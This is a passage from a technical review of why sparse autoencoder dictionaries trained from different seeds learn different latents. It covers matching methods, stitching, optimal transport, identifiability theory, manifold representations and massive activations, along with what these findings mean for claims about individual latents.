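|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per dictionary | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active latents per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Passed by the single match, of 2,560 | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Passed by greedy selection | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Passed by ridge regression | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |
| Weak matches | 2,048 | 1,222 | 544 |
| Weak matches passed by greedy selection | 0 | 0 | 5 |
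| Weak matches passed by ridge regression | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Weak matches for which greedy selection chose nothing | 1,953 | 1,088 | 466 |

Ridge regression could use thousands of latents with any weights, yet it rebuilt at most 2% of the weakly matched latents in any setting. It helped more with latents that already had a good match. Greedy selection found no latent worth adding for 86–95% of the weakly matched latents. This is strong evidence that the contribution of a typical unmatched latent in these dictionaries isn't split among several latents in the other run.

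The experiment's setup may have made the result worse than it would be elsewhere. The dictionaries use an L1 penalty and are dense, with 9% of latents active on each token in the worst setting, compared with 0.4% in Gerasimov's GPT-2 runs. They learned from only 4,000 images, each repeated roughly 80 to 100 times, so rare latents may be poorly determined. Nobody has published the same test for a language model. The strict bound is a less likely explanation, because when it was doubled to 0.5 in the setting Li used to develop the method, 50% of all pairs passed with ridge regression, compared with 46% with the single match.

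### What replacing one latent can't detect

A larger limitation is that the test rebuilds one latent at a time, so two runs can fail it even when they reconstruct every token identically. The table below gives the lowest layer error that any fixed weights can achieve in some simple cases. In each case, all categories are equally common and equally strong, and both runs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

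| Target latent in one run | Latents available in the other run | Lowest layer error |
|---|---|---|
| A parent | Three children with the same direction, one firing at a time | 0 |
| One of those children | The parent | 0.67 |
| "Blue" | "Blue square", "blue circle", "blue triangle" | 0.50 |
| "Blue square" | "Blue" and "square" | 0.67 |
| b₁ from the four-dimensional rotation | a₁ to a₄ | 0.30 |

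The parent fires on three times as many tokens as the child, so any weight large enough to reproduce the child's contribution also adds a lot on the two thirds of the parent's tokens where the child doesn't fire. A weight of 1/3 minimizes the squared error, but it still leaves two thirds of the squared size of the child's contribution unexplained.

For the rotation, suppose that b₁ fires alone on half of its tokens and together with b₂ on the other half, always with a value of 1. When b₁ fires alone, all four of run A's latents fire at 0.5 and add up to b₁ exactly. When b₂ fires as well, the activation is b₁ + b₂ = a₁ + a₂, so a₁ and a₂ fire at 1 while a₃ and a₄ don't fire. Because b₂ cancels the part of b₁ that lies along a₃ and a₄, run A's active latents can't rebuild b₁'s separate contribution on these tokens, even though the two runs have the same span and the same reconstructions.

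Only a parent with clean children would pass Li's test. Such a parent and child have a decoder cosine of 1, so they count as a weak match only if their encoder rows differ. If clean three-way splits explained most of the weak matches, about a quarter of the targets would be parents and should pass. Far fewer did, so such splits are uncommon. The results are much weaker evidence about rotations or about mixtures such as colours and shapes.

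Detecting these requires comparing one group of latents with another. In every row of the table, the summed contributions of the complete groups are identical on every token. For instance, the six latents for separate colours and shapes add up to the same vector as the nine for combinations, even though none of the fifteen can be rebuilt individually.

### Swapping groups between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a method of this kind, called stitching, to compare dictionaries of different sizes. They inserted single latents and also swapped groups of latents. They linked a latent in the smaller dictionary to one in the larger whenever their decoder cosine exceeded the threshold, and each set of linked latents formed a group. They then replaced the smaller dictionary's latents in a group with the larger dictionary's latents in the smaller dictionary's reconstruction.

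Leask's team call a latent in the larger dictionary novel if it has no such link. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no counterpart above 0.7 in a dictionary of 768. The team went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four steps by first adding the novel latents and then swapping the linked groups. On average, both operations improved the reconstruction. Some latents in the larger dictionaries were linked to several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would be.

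Adding a contribution g to a reconstruction with remaining error e changes the squared error by ‖g‖² − 2e · g. The error therefore falls only if, on average, the first reconstruction is missing more than half of what the new latent adds. In the rotation above, run A leaves no error, so inserting b₁ can only increase it, which correctly indicates that run A isn't missing anything.

Another check, which doesn't require inserting latents, is whether a dictionary's reconstruction error is higher on tokens where the other dictionary's unmatched latent fires. The larger dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest counterparts in the smaller one had a cosine of about 0.3. On tokens where this latent fired, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error also rose, but only from 2.23 to 2.52. The other novel latents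 showed a similar pattern on average. With two equal-sized runs, if one run reconstructs tokens unusually badly where the other's unmatched latent fires, it is probably missing what that latent represents.

### Decomposing directions with a second autoencoder

Leask and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of another, treating each direction as an activation. Their meta-autoencoder had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to represent each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

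The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Leask's team concluded that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones represent separately. But the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. It also considers only which way latents point, not when they fire, and a latent for Einstein can point partly along "Germany" without ever firing when a "Germany" latent does.

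Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, interpret splitting differently. They assume that every representation is a sparse sum of fixed atomic features, and prove that well-trained dictionaries then recover more of the most common features as dictionary size increases. Large enough dictionaries should therefore contain both parents and children. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models and found cases where a parent faded at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in each of five larger dictionaries.

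On this view, one run learns a parent latent and another learns its children because the dictionaries are too small, and at a larger size both runs should learn all of them. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and Belrose's experiments, in which agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries grew. But the theory requires near-optimal training and an appropriate number of active latents, and those experiments may not have met either condition.

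### Letting one latent correspond to several

Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Each latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. The penalty for moving a unit of weight from a latent in one run to a latent in the other is 2(1 − ρ), with the same ρ as in the layer error. It is 0 for latents that fire identically and 2 for latents that never fire together. The resulting plan gives the fraction of each latent's weight that goes to each latent in the other run.

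In their model of a split, a parent and its children have the same direction, and exactly one child fires whenever the parent does. If three children account for a half, a quarter and a quarter of the parent's squared activation, their similarities to the parent are the square roots of those shares: 0.71, 0.5 and 0.5. One-to-one matching would pair the parent with only one child, at best the first. The transport plan divides the parent's weight among all three in proportion to their shares.

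They also model absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some inputs and a more specific latent adds its contribution there instead. Suppose that run A has a latent for animals and another for dogs, and both fire on "dog". In run B, the animal latent does not fire on "dog", and a single latent adds both contributions. If dogs account for 20% of the squared activation of run A's animal latent, the plan assigns 80% of that latent's weight to run B's animal latent and 20% to the combined one. It assigns all of the dog latent's weight to the combined one.

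These results hold for the few latents in question, but in a complete dictionary all latents compete for the same weight. The plan also depends on a penalty, with strength ε, that favours spreading the weight out and keeps the computation stable. The absorption result is exact only as ε approaches zero.

The team applied the method to autoencoders with different seeds, starting with five small dictionaries of 64 latents for TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model that writes children's stories. Without the penalty, the average cost between two runs was about 0.7, which corresponds to an average ρ of 0.65. Only 1% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, but about 30% had one with a ρ that high. Latents can evidently agree much more in when they fire than in direction, although 16 of the 64 latents are active on each token, so even unrelated latents often fire together.

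One pair of latents, which both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my", looks like a narrow latent inside a broader one. The plan sends 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this is only 54.76% of the weight the second receives, an asymmetry that a single similarity score would not show.

In larger dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and TinyStories-33M, the weakest latents, which together carry about 10% of the squared activation, caused 28–40% of the added error between runs. The strongest latents, which carry half of the squared activation, caused only 16–29%. This is consistent with unmatched latents being rarer on average.

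The penalty makes it risky to count a latent's counterparts. In TinyStories-1M, the weight of an average latent was spread over the equivalent of 2.7 latents at ε = 0.03, 5.7 at 0.10 and 24 at 0.30. When the team compared Pythia dictionaries with themselves at ε = 0.10, less than 30% of the weight stayed on the latents it came from, and this apparent splitting was entirely due to the method. A plan between two runs is therefore meaningful only when compared with the plan for each run with itself.

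The activation-based cost also ignores directions, so two latents that fire together but add unrelated vectors appear identical. One remedy is to replace ρ with cρ, which is the cosine between the two latents' contributions and fits into the same framework.

### Applying the tests to two seeds

None of these studies has exchanged small groups of latents between equal-sized dictionaries trained from different seeds, although the components needed for such a test exist. A researcher could start from an unmatched latent and collect candidates in the other run that fire with it or help to reconstruct its direction. Leask's linking rule would not work for this step, because no cosine in the rotation example is high enough for a link. The researcher would then use each candidate to find further latents in the first run, and continue until adding more no longer brings the groups' summed contributions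 closer together. The researcher should choose the groups on some documents and measure the agreement on others.

| Test | Split | Rotation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding one latent from several | Works for the parent but not for its children | Fails for most latents on both sides | Fails on both sides |
| Swapping small groups | Exchanging one latent for several leaves the error unchanged | Only exchanging several for several leaves it unchanged | No small exchange works, or adding the latent alone lowers the error |
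| One meta-autoencoder for both runs | The children share a meta-latent with the parent | Both groups mix the same few meta-latents | The groups use different meta-latents or fit badly |
| Optimal transport | The parent's weight divides among children that send nearly all of theirs back | Weight spreads both ways within a small block | Weight scatters at about the cost for unrelated latents |

The outcomes in the table are for clean cases. Swapping groups can't distinguish a rotation from the colour-and-shape example, since both require exchanging several latents for several others. Distinguishing them also requires looking at the firing patterns. In the colour-and-shape example, "blue" is active exactly when one of three combined latents is.

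Group size is the main variable to control. Exchanging the complete dictionaries always leaves the error nearly unchanged, because both runs reconstruct the same activations. A successful swap of four latents for four is good evidence of a local change of basis, but almost any two runs would be expected to allow a swap of 4,000 for 4,000. Researchers should therefore report the error at each group size, alongside the error for same-sized groups that start from a randomly chosen latent in the other run. Even the simplest version of this test would be informative for the zinc latents in Boltz-1, whose low subspace overlap left open whether a few latents in another run could represent them jointly.

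## Why separate runs divide the same subspace differently

Two runs can learn different latents only if more than one dictionary fits the activations about equally well. Whether this happens depends on both the autoencoder and the activations, and there are several proposed explanations for it.

### Which changes leave a sparse autoencoder the same

Some changes to a dictionary don't affect the fit. Reordering the latents changes only their numbering. Multiplying a latent's encoder row and bias by a positive number and dividing its decoder direction by the same number doesn't change its contribution, although under the TopK rule this holds only if the rescaled latent doesn't cross the cutoff. Neither change can produce an unmatched latent, because matching ignores order and the decoder cosine ignores length.

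Rotating the latents within their span is different, because it generally changes how many of them have to fire. In the earlier four-dimensional example, run A has latents along the axes a₁ to a₄, and each latent in run B mixes all four. A point on the first axis needs one active latent in run A but four in run B:

a₁ = ½b₁ + ½b₂ + ½b₃ + ½b₄.

The other axes are worse for run B. For instance,

a₂ = ½b₁ + ½b₂ − ½b₃ − ½b₄,

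but activation values can't be negative. The closest run B can get is to fire b₁ and b₂ at ½, which leaves half of the squared length of a₂ unexplained. If the activations lie along the four axes, run A's dictionary is clearly better, and training has a reason to find it. If they are spread evenly over all directions in the four-dimensional space, both dictionaries have the same average error and sparsity, and so does every other rotation of them. A rotation is therefore a true symmetry only where the activations have no preferred axes.

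A linear autoencoder, which has no activation function and no sparsity requirement, has this freedom whatever the data. If E is the encoder matrix and D the decoder matrix, the reconstruction is DEx, and any invertible matrix M gives

(DM⁻¹)(ME)x = DEx.

Minimizing squared error can determine the subspace but not the axes within it, which depend on the training procedure. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that the resulting choice of M also determines whether distances between encoded inputs agree across runs. In a sparse autoencoder, only sparsity can narrow the choice of axes.

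### When sparsity determines the dictionary

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to reach approximately the same dictionary and activation values, apart from order and sign. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) derive conditions for this from a theorem by Hillar and Sommer.

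The main requirement is that no two different combinations of at most k active latents produce the same vector. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states this in terms of the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent (meaning one is a weighted sum of the others). The spark must exceed 2k, because if two such combinations produced the same vector, their difference would be a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent.

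Song and colleagues show that two TopK dictionaries must agree, up to order and scale, if three conditions hold. Each code must have at most k active latents, which TopK ensures. The reconstruction error must be close to zero on sufficiently varied data. For a vector built from any k latents, the encoder must recover the activation values used to build it.

The theorem's "sufficiently varied" condition is demanding. The number of examples it uses is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is about 10³⁶³ examples, while a typical training run sees about 10⁹ tokens. Much less data can be enough in practice. Song's team tested synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three active at a time. The formula gives 940,800 examples for this case, but TopK autoencoders trained on 50,000 recovered the features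 with an average absolute cosine of 0.97.

Real dictionaries also fail to meet the other conditions. The GPT-2 autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained explain 89% of the variance, so their error is well above zero. Any d + 1 directions in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and k can be at most d/2. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* gives results for Pythia 70M, which has 512 dimensions and therefore a limit of k = 256. The share of latents that recur in both of the other runs is 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. More than two thirds of the latents at k = 256 never fire, but even among the rest only about 16% recur.

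The Boltz-1 dictionaries of Jedryszek and Crook have 256 active latents in 384 dimensions, which is above the ceiling, so the theorem can't apply to them. But its conditions are only sufficient, so latents can recur even when the conditions aren't met, and many of the amino-acid latents in these dictionaries do.

Classical dictionary learning also allows negative weights, but most sparse autoencoders do not, so they need two latents with opposite directions to represent a feature that can point either way along a line. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the absolute cosine between two such latents is close to 1, a known obstacle to unique solutions.

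The spark condition fails most easily where many features share few dimensions. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with three or more latents in one plane has a spark of at most three, and the theorem covers only k = 1. When two features in the plane are active together, many other pairs could have produced the same sum.

### Dictionaries with too many or too few latents

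Runs can also disagree because the dictionary is the wrong size. Song's team measured agreement on synthetic data as the mean absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching. With 160 latents for 80 true features, a run's latents matched the true features at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. They attribute the gap to selection ambiguity, in which several latents are about equally good versions of one feature and runs settle on different ones. Surplus latents with no feature left to represent could also produce the gap. In either case, unmatched latents don't mean that the other run missed a feature.

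With 80 latents for 800 features, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Each run has to merge or leave out most of the features, so an unmatched latent may represent something absent from the other run. The shortage mainly affects rare features, because training gives common ones more than their proportional share of latents. In two TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M, the mean cosine between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and rose to 0.96 for the most frequent group.

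A shortage of latents should show up in the reconstruction-error check described earlier, and it should ease as dictionaries grow. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share in layer 4 of GPT-2 fell from 22% to 9% when the dictionary became four times larger. But in one layer of Pythia 160M, they found that the share rose sharply as the dictionary grew, so a shortage of latents can't be the whole explanation.

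The type of autoencoder also matters, but studies disagree about which type is more consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries agree more than ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov's team, who classed 0.3% of ReLU latents in GPT-2 as unstable, compared with 9.8% for TopK at similar sparsity. Scoring may explain part of the conflict, because Song's team average over the whole dictionary, and their ReLU dictionaries contain many latents that rarely fire and match poorly.

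### Many features in one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model to test whether putting many features into few dimensions is enough to make latents unstable. The model has 80 features with generic directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 that all lie in one plane. Each example is the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly. The planar features reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces spanned by the corresponding latents were clearly more similar across runs than random subspaces. The difference between generic and planar features also appeared with other subspace dimensions and sparsity levels.

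The planar features are ambiguous partly because they often occur together. If each example's eight features are chosen uniformly at random without repeats, about half of the examples contain at least two planar features. About a third contain exactly one, which would reveal its direction, but learning that direction exactly would improve reconstruction only slightly. If a run spreads 20 latents evenly around the plane, they are 18 degrees apart, so every planar feature is within 9 degrees of one of them. Firing that latent alone leaves at most 2.4% of the feature's squared length unexplained.

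This simple picture doesn't fit the 25% figure, however. If the usual threshold of 0.7 applies, two directions in a plane match when they are within about 45.6 degrees of each other, so a random direction matches a given one with a probability of about 91/360, or 25%. This equals the observed rate, but it is the chance of a match with a single latent. With several latents in the plane, the chance that at least one matches is much higher. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of dimensions the latents share.

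| Dimensions of the shared subspace | Match with one random latent | Match with at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 15% | 96% |
| 4 | 9% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 15% |

If both runs had 20 latents spread around the same plane, nearly all of them would match, however the seed had rotated them. A failure to match could mean that the other run had only about one latent in the plane, that the threshold was stricter, or that the latents lean out of the plane. Two latents with half of their squared length outside the plane, in unrelated directions, have a cosine of at most 0.5. The runs would then differ in what each latent mixes in from outside the plane as well as in its angle within it.

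The table also shows that choosing axes freely rarely produces unmatched latents in a plane but almost always does in a subspace with many dimensions. The unstable region in GPT-2 has hundreds of dimensions, so a rotation there would leave hardly any latents matched. The synthetic model shows that features in few dimensions can be unstable, but the numbers from its plane are a poor guide to those in a real model.

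In the synthetic model, the ambiguity is at least partly a failure of training, because the data contain enough information to recover the true planar directions better than the autoencoder did. Gerasimov's team selected examples in which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of all the other latents from the activation, and clustered what remained. If the generic features are correct, this remainder is close to one true planar feature. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the unstable decoder directions they replaced. However, the method required knowing the number of planar features, and retraining the encoder around the new directions didn't improve the explained variance.

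The same calculation could help identify this mechanism in a language model. If the remainders formed the same tight clusters in both runs, the runs would have divided a shared set of features differently. If the remainders were spread smoothly over the subspace, that would suggest the subspace has no preferred axes.

### Crowded latents recur more often

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that latents with many close neighbours are more stable across runs. Its initial hypothesis was the opposite, that crowding makes directions ambiguous and therefore less stable. It defines crowding as a latent's mean decoder cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The main experiment compares three seeds on Pythia 70M and counts a latent as stable if it has a match above 0.7 in both other runs, and unstable if it has none in either.

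Crowded latents were more likely to be stable. A randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time, where 50% is chance. Firing frequency was a much weaker predictor, at 61%. Six statistics combined reached 87%. In GPT-2 small, crowding was again the best single predictor, but only at 70%.

Two checks make it unlikely that crowded latents have close matches simply because more nearby directions could pass for one. When the researchers rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but breaks any correspondence, crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance. The activations of stable latents and their matches also had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. In the most crowded tenth of the latents, the correlation was 0.95. So the other run contains the same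 latent, not just some member of the same subspace. The activation comparisons cover only stable latents, which leaves open what the unmatched ones have in common.

The result is evidence against the idea that instability usually comes from planes full of similar directions. Twenty directions spaced evenly around a plane have a crowding score of 0.53, so if such groups were common, high crowding should often go with instability. The result is compatible with a rotation in a larger subspace, since four perpendicular latents have a crowding score of zero and can still be rotated. The researchers suggest that crowded regions correspond to important concepts that every run represents with many latents, while isolated latents may arise by chance from the starting weights. They have not tested this explanation directly.

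### Concepts that lie on curves

A flat subspace containing a few features may also be the wrong model for many concepts. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week along a circle, years along a helix and temperatures along a line. They call such shapes manifolds and treat an activation as the sum of points from several of them. Several sets of latents may cover such a shape equally well.

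Bhalla's team distinguish three ways for a sparse autoencoder to represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold and is active at every point. In tiling by local detectors, which they also call shattering, each latent fires on its own stretch of the manifold. In dilution, many latents with overlapping stretches fire at each point, and no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

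They prove a sufficient condition for a group of latents to capture a manifold. Suppose the manifold lies in an r-dimensional subspace, some r latents span exactly this subspace, and the absolute cosine between any two latents in the dictionary is below 1/(2r − 1). If the autoencoder reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most λ, then an ideal sparse encoder using the same dictionary can reconstruct it from those r latents alone, with an error of at most a constant times λ.

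The theorem assumes that such a group exists, so it doesn't show that training will find one. Two runs could also satisfy it with different axes for the same subspace, so it doesn't determine a basis. The limit on cosines is strict, at 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a shape in three dimensions. Even 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would include pairs with a cosine of about 0.2. The proof also allows negative weights. With only positive weights, two latents cover a wedge of less than 180 degrees, so a full circle around the origin needs at least three.

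To test these ideas where the answer is known, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and k between 3 and 25 on two million examples, each combining points from four of the manifolds. For each manifold, they kept only as many latents as its subspace has dimensions and measured how well those latents reconstructed it.

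Reconstruction from these small groups was best at about k = 4. It was worse at lower k, where unrelated groups shared each manifold, and at higher k, where many latents were redundant. A peak at k = 4 is surprising for capture in the strict sense, because the four manifolds in an example span ten or eleven dimensions on average, more than four active latents can span. Clean groups in the firing patterns appeared at higher k, about 8 to 16. The experiment supports the claim that sparsity changes how an autoencoder divides a manifold, but the best k depends on the measure used.

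Comparing two runs requires finding these groups first, and decoder cosines can't link perpendicular latents. Bhalla's team therefore use the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It records whether each latent i is active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = −1) and assigns each pattern a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often a latent fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when two latents are independent given the state of all the others, so it excludes pairs that seem related only because a third latent is active with both. A positive coupling means that the two tend to fire together, and a negative one that each tends to exclude the other. An algorithm then collects latents with strong couplings of either sign into groups.

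| Representation | Size of the group | Couplings within it | How two runs might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the dimension of the subspace | Mostly positive | Different axes for the same subspace |
| Local detectors | Much larger | Mostly negative | Different boundaries between stretches |
| Dilution | Much larger | Mixed | Different redundant sets, with no clear one-to-one relation |

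The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one latent fires given that another does, were best at separating latents for colours, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Decoder cosine and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. The test was small, with only three latents per concept. Applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also a group for uncertainty in scientific measurements that the researchers had not been looking for.

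The Llama dictionaries mostly show dilution. Reconstruction of a manifold keeps improving as latents are added, well beyond the number its subspace would require. In the manifold of years, some latents fire on years with a particular last digit, and others respond to the decade. With this much redundancy, different starting weights could easily lead to different sets of latents.

Bhalla and colleagues propose this as an explanation of instability, but they compared different types of autoencoder rather than different seeds. They found weak agreement between decoder directions but strong agreement between activations on inputs from a given manifold. The strong agreement is less informative than it looks because, as the researchers note, any autoencoder that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve their geometry.

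Local detectors alone can't easily explain unmatched latents for simple shapes either. If four or more latents are spaced evenly around a circle in a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, so latents from two runs that divide the circle differently would still match at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. Curves in more dimensions leave more room for disagreement, as do latents that combine part of a curve with something else. The most direct test would be to fit the Ising model separately in two runs and compare the spans of corresponding groups. If the spans agreed but the individual latents didn't, that would support the explanation.

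### One dominant direction

The clearest evidence for a cause comes from massive activations, an extreme case in which early layers of many language models write very large values into a few dimensions on certain tokens, often the first in a text. These activations help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their content. In the middle layers of the ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the resulting dominant direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance.

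Under TopK, one aligned latent can represent a direction as well as several angled latents whose perpendicular components cancel, as long as there are enough active latents to spare. An L1 penalty favors the single aligned latent because it penalizes the sum of the activations. If the signal has size a and two latents each lie at an angle θ to it, their activations have to add up to a/cos θ. At 60 degrees, that is twice the activation of a single aligned latent.

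Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 raised the share of latents with a match in another run from 6% to 95% among the 50 whose removal most increased the next-token loss. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Initializing one latent along the dominant direction, without the penalty, raised the share from 5.5% to 68%, although reconstruction outside that direction got somewhat worse. Both interventions changed how the autoencoder could divide the direction, so they are much stronger evidence that this division affects stability than a correlation between geometry and stability would be. They also suggest one reason why ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty often agree more than TopK dictionaries.

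About 1% of the latents that fire, between 38 and 106 per dictionary, share the dominant direction. At most 2.6% of these latents have a match in another run, depending on the model. But the few latents that point almost exactly along the direction recur in every run, so intermediate alignment with the first principal component is a simple sign of this mechanism.

Cancellation explains why nearly all of the most important latents in GPT-2 can be unmatched even though unstable latents usually matter little. Suppose two latents lie 80 degrees to either side of a signal of size a, so that their sideways parts cancel. Removing one leaves a squared error of about 8.3a², while removing both loses the whole signal but leaves an error of only a². In four models, removing only the sideways parts of the most important latents did 88–100% as much damage as removing those latents entirely.

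These latents thus score as highly important partly because the researchers set one latent at a time to zero. When they instead replaced a latent's positive activation values with other positive values from its own range, 83% of the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 had a match. In Pythia 1.4B only 28% did, so the choice of intervention doesn't fully explain the missing matches. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation in every model, consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents matter more on average.

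The most direct remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back after reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that had a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But it hardly changed agreement between whole dictionaries. In GPT-2, the share of all latents with a match went from 47% to 44%. The dominant direction therefore explains why many of the latents that seem most important fail to recur, but not why more than half of the GPT-2 dictionary has no match.

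## What subspace agreement allows one to claim about a single latent

Researchers use latents to make three kinds of claim: that a latent represents some concept X, that removing the latent removes X, and that the model computes with the units in the dictionary. Each claim is about a single direction. If another run recovers the span of a group of latents but not the individual latents, the evidence applies to the group and supports only part of the original claim.

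### A concept that occupies a plane

Suppose that a model places the twelve months evenly on a circle of radius one, with January at 0 degrees, February at 30 and so on. Run A has three latents, which point towards January, May and September. Run B's three latents point towards March, July and November. The closest directions from different runs are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5, so all six latents are unmatched, yet both groups span the same plane. Let each latent fire with the value

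z = ⅔(1 + cos α),

where α is the angle between the current month and the latent's direction. In either run, the three contributions then add up exactly to the month's vector.

| | January latent in run A | March latent in run B | All three latents of either run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest response | January | March | Same total for every month |
| What removal leaves of January | A vector a third as long, pointing to July | The exact vector for November | Nothing in the plane |
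| Months that are still distinct after removal | All twelve | All twelve | None |
| Effect of steering on April | Halfway between February and March, at 1.4 times the normal length | Halfway between March and April, at 1.9 times the normal length | Any chosen month, at the normal length |

In the last row, steering with a single latent adds one unit of its direction, and steering with all three replaces the whole component in the plane.

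Someone who reads the texts that most strongly activate run A's January latent will find December, January and February, and may call it a winter latent. The March latent in run B looks like an early-spring latent. Both labels correctly describe the strongest responses, but whether the dictionary contains a winter latent at all depends on the seed. One can still claim that the three latents together represent the month.

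The claim about removal is weaker. Removing the January latent shrinks the circle to a third of its width along the January–July axis and shifts it towards July. The twelve months still have different positions, so later layers can in principle tell them all apart. A drop in the probability of the word "January" would show that the latent affects that probability, but not that the model has lost its information about the month. Only removing the whole plane removes that information, and the result is the same in both runs.

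Steering has a similar problem, because adding one latent's direction usually moves the activation off the circle. Bhalla and colleagues give this as a reason steering with single latents is often ineffective or brittle. When they moved Llama's activations between the average positions of two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly.

This example is an easy case for subspace agreement, because the shared subspace has two dimensions and contains a single concept. The region that Gerasimov and colleagues found for the unstable latents of GPT-2 has about 500 effective dimensions, enough for hundreds of concepts. If we know only that a latent lies in such a region, we know almost nothing about what it represents or which other latents belong with it.

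### What should count as a unit

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They argue against canonical latents because no dictionary size seems to meet all three conditions. Small dictionaries are incomplete, while large ones contain latents, such as the one for Einstein, that combine concepts smaller dictionaries keep separate. Disagreement between seeds is also evidence against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard a dictionary as a useful decomposition rather than a list of the model's own units.

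On this view, two different dictionaries of the same model can both be useful. This is convincing for tasks whose results can be checked without the dictionary. If a latent leads a researcher to mislabelled training data, the data are mislabelled whether or not the researcher would have found them using a dictionary trained from another seed. The view does not support the claim that the model itself uses the dictionary's latents, and its proponents mostly give up that claim.

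Bhalla and colleagues would apply the claim to geometric objects, such as the circle of months, which they argue should replace single latents as the basic units of interpretability. The main attraction is that this would explain why seeds disagree and why steering is brittle. It would also explain why automated explanations can mislead, since a direction has no clear meaning without the rest of its group of latents. These groups are hard to find. Bhalla's team acknowledge that assembling them after training is unreliable because some latents respond to parts of several objects, though they consider it the best option available. Because the researcher constructs the groups, they too have to recur across runs.

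Peng and colleagues dispute that such objects require a different kind of unit. They point out that ordinary latents trace a curve if their activations are correlated in the right way, and they recover the curves for dates and colours from small sets of latents. A circle is therefore compatible with both views. Checking whether the latents along the circle are the same in every run would distinguish them.

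Song and colleagues hold that individual latents can recur across seeds and that researchers should insist that they do. Their best argument is that if the latents change with the seed, other researchers cannot check or extend an explanation of a behaviour as a circuit of interacting latents. They also show that agreement can be much better than the pessimistic figures suggest. With TopK, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.82 for Pythia 160M and 0.79 for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.47 and 0.57 for ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty.

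An average of 0.82 can include many poorly matched pairs. Between two of these Pythia dictionaries, 17% of matched latent pairs had a cosine below 0.58. Song's team had a language model explain each latent in a sample of pairs, then rate the similarity of the two explanations in each pair from 1 to 10.

| Decoder cosine | Pairs | Average similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
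| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

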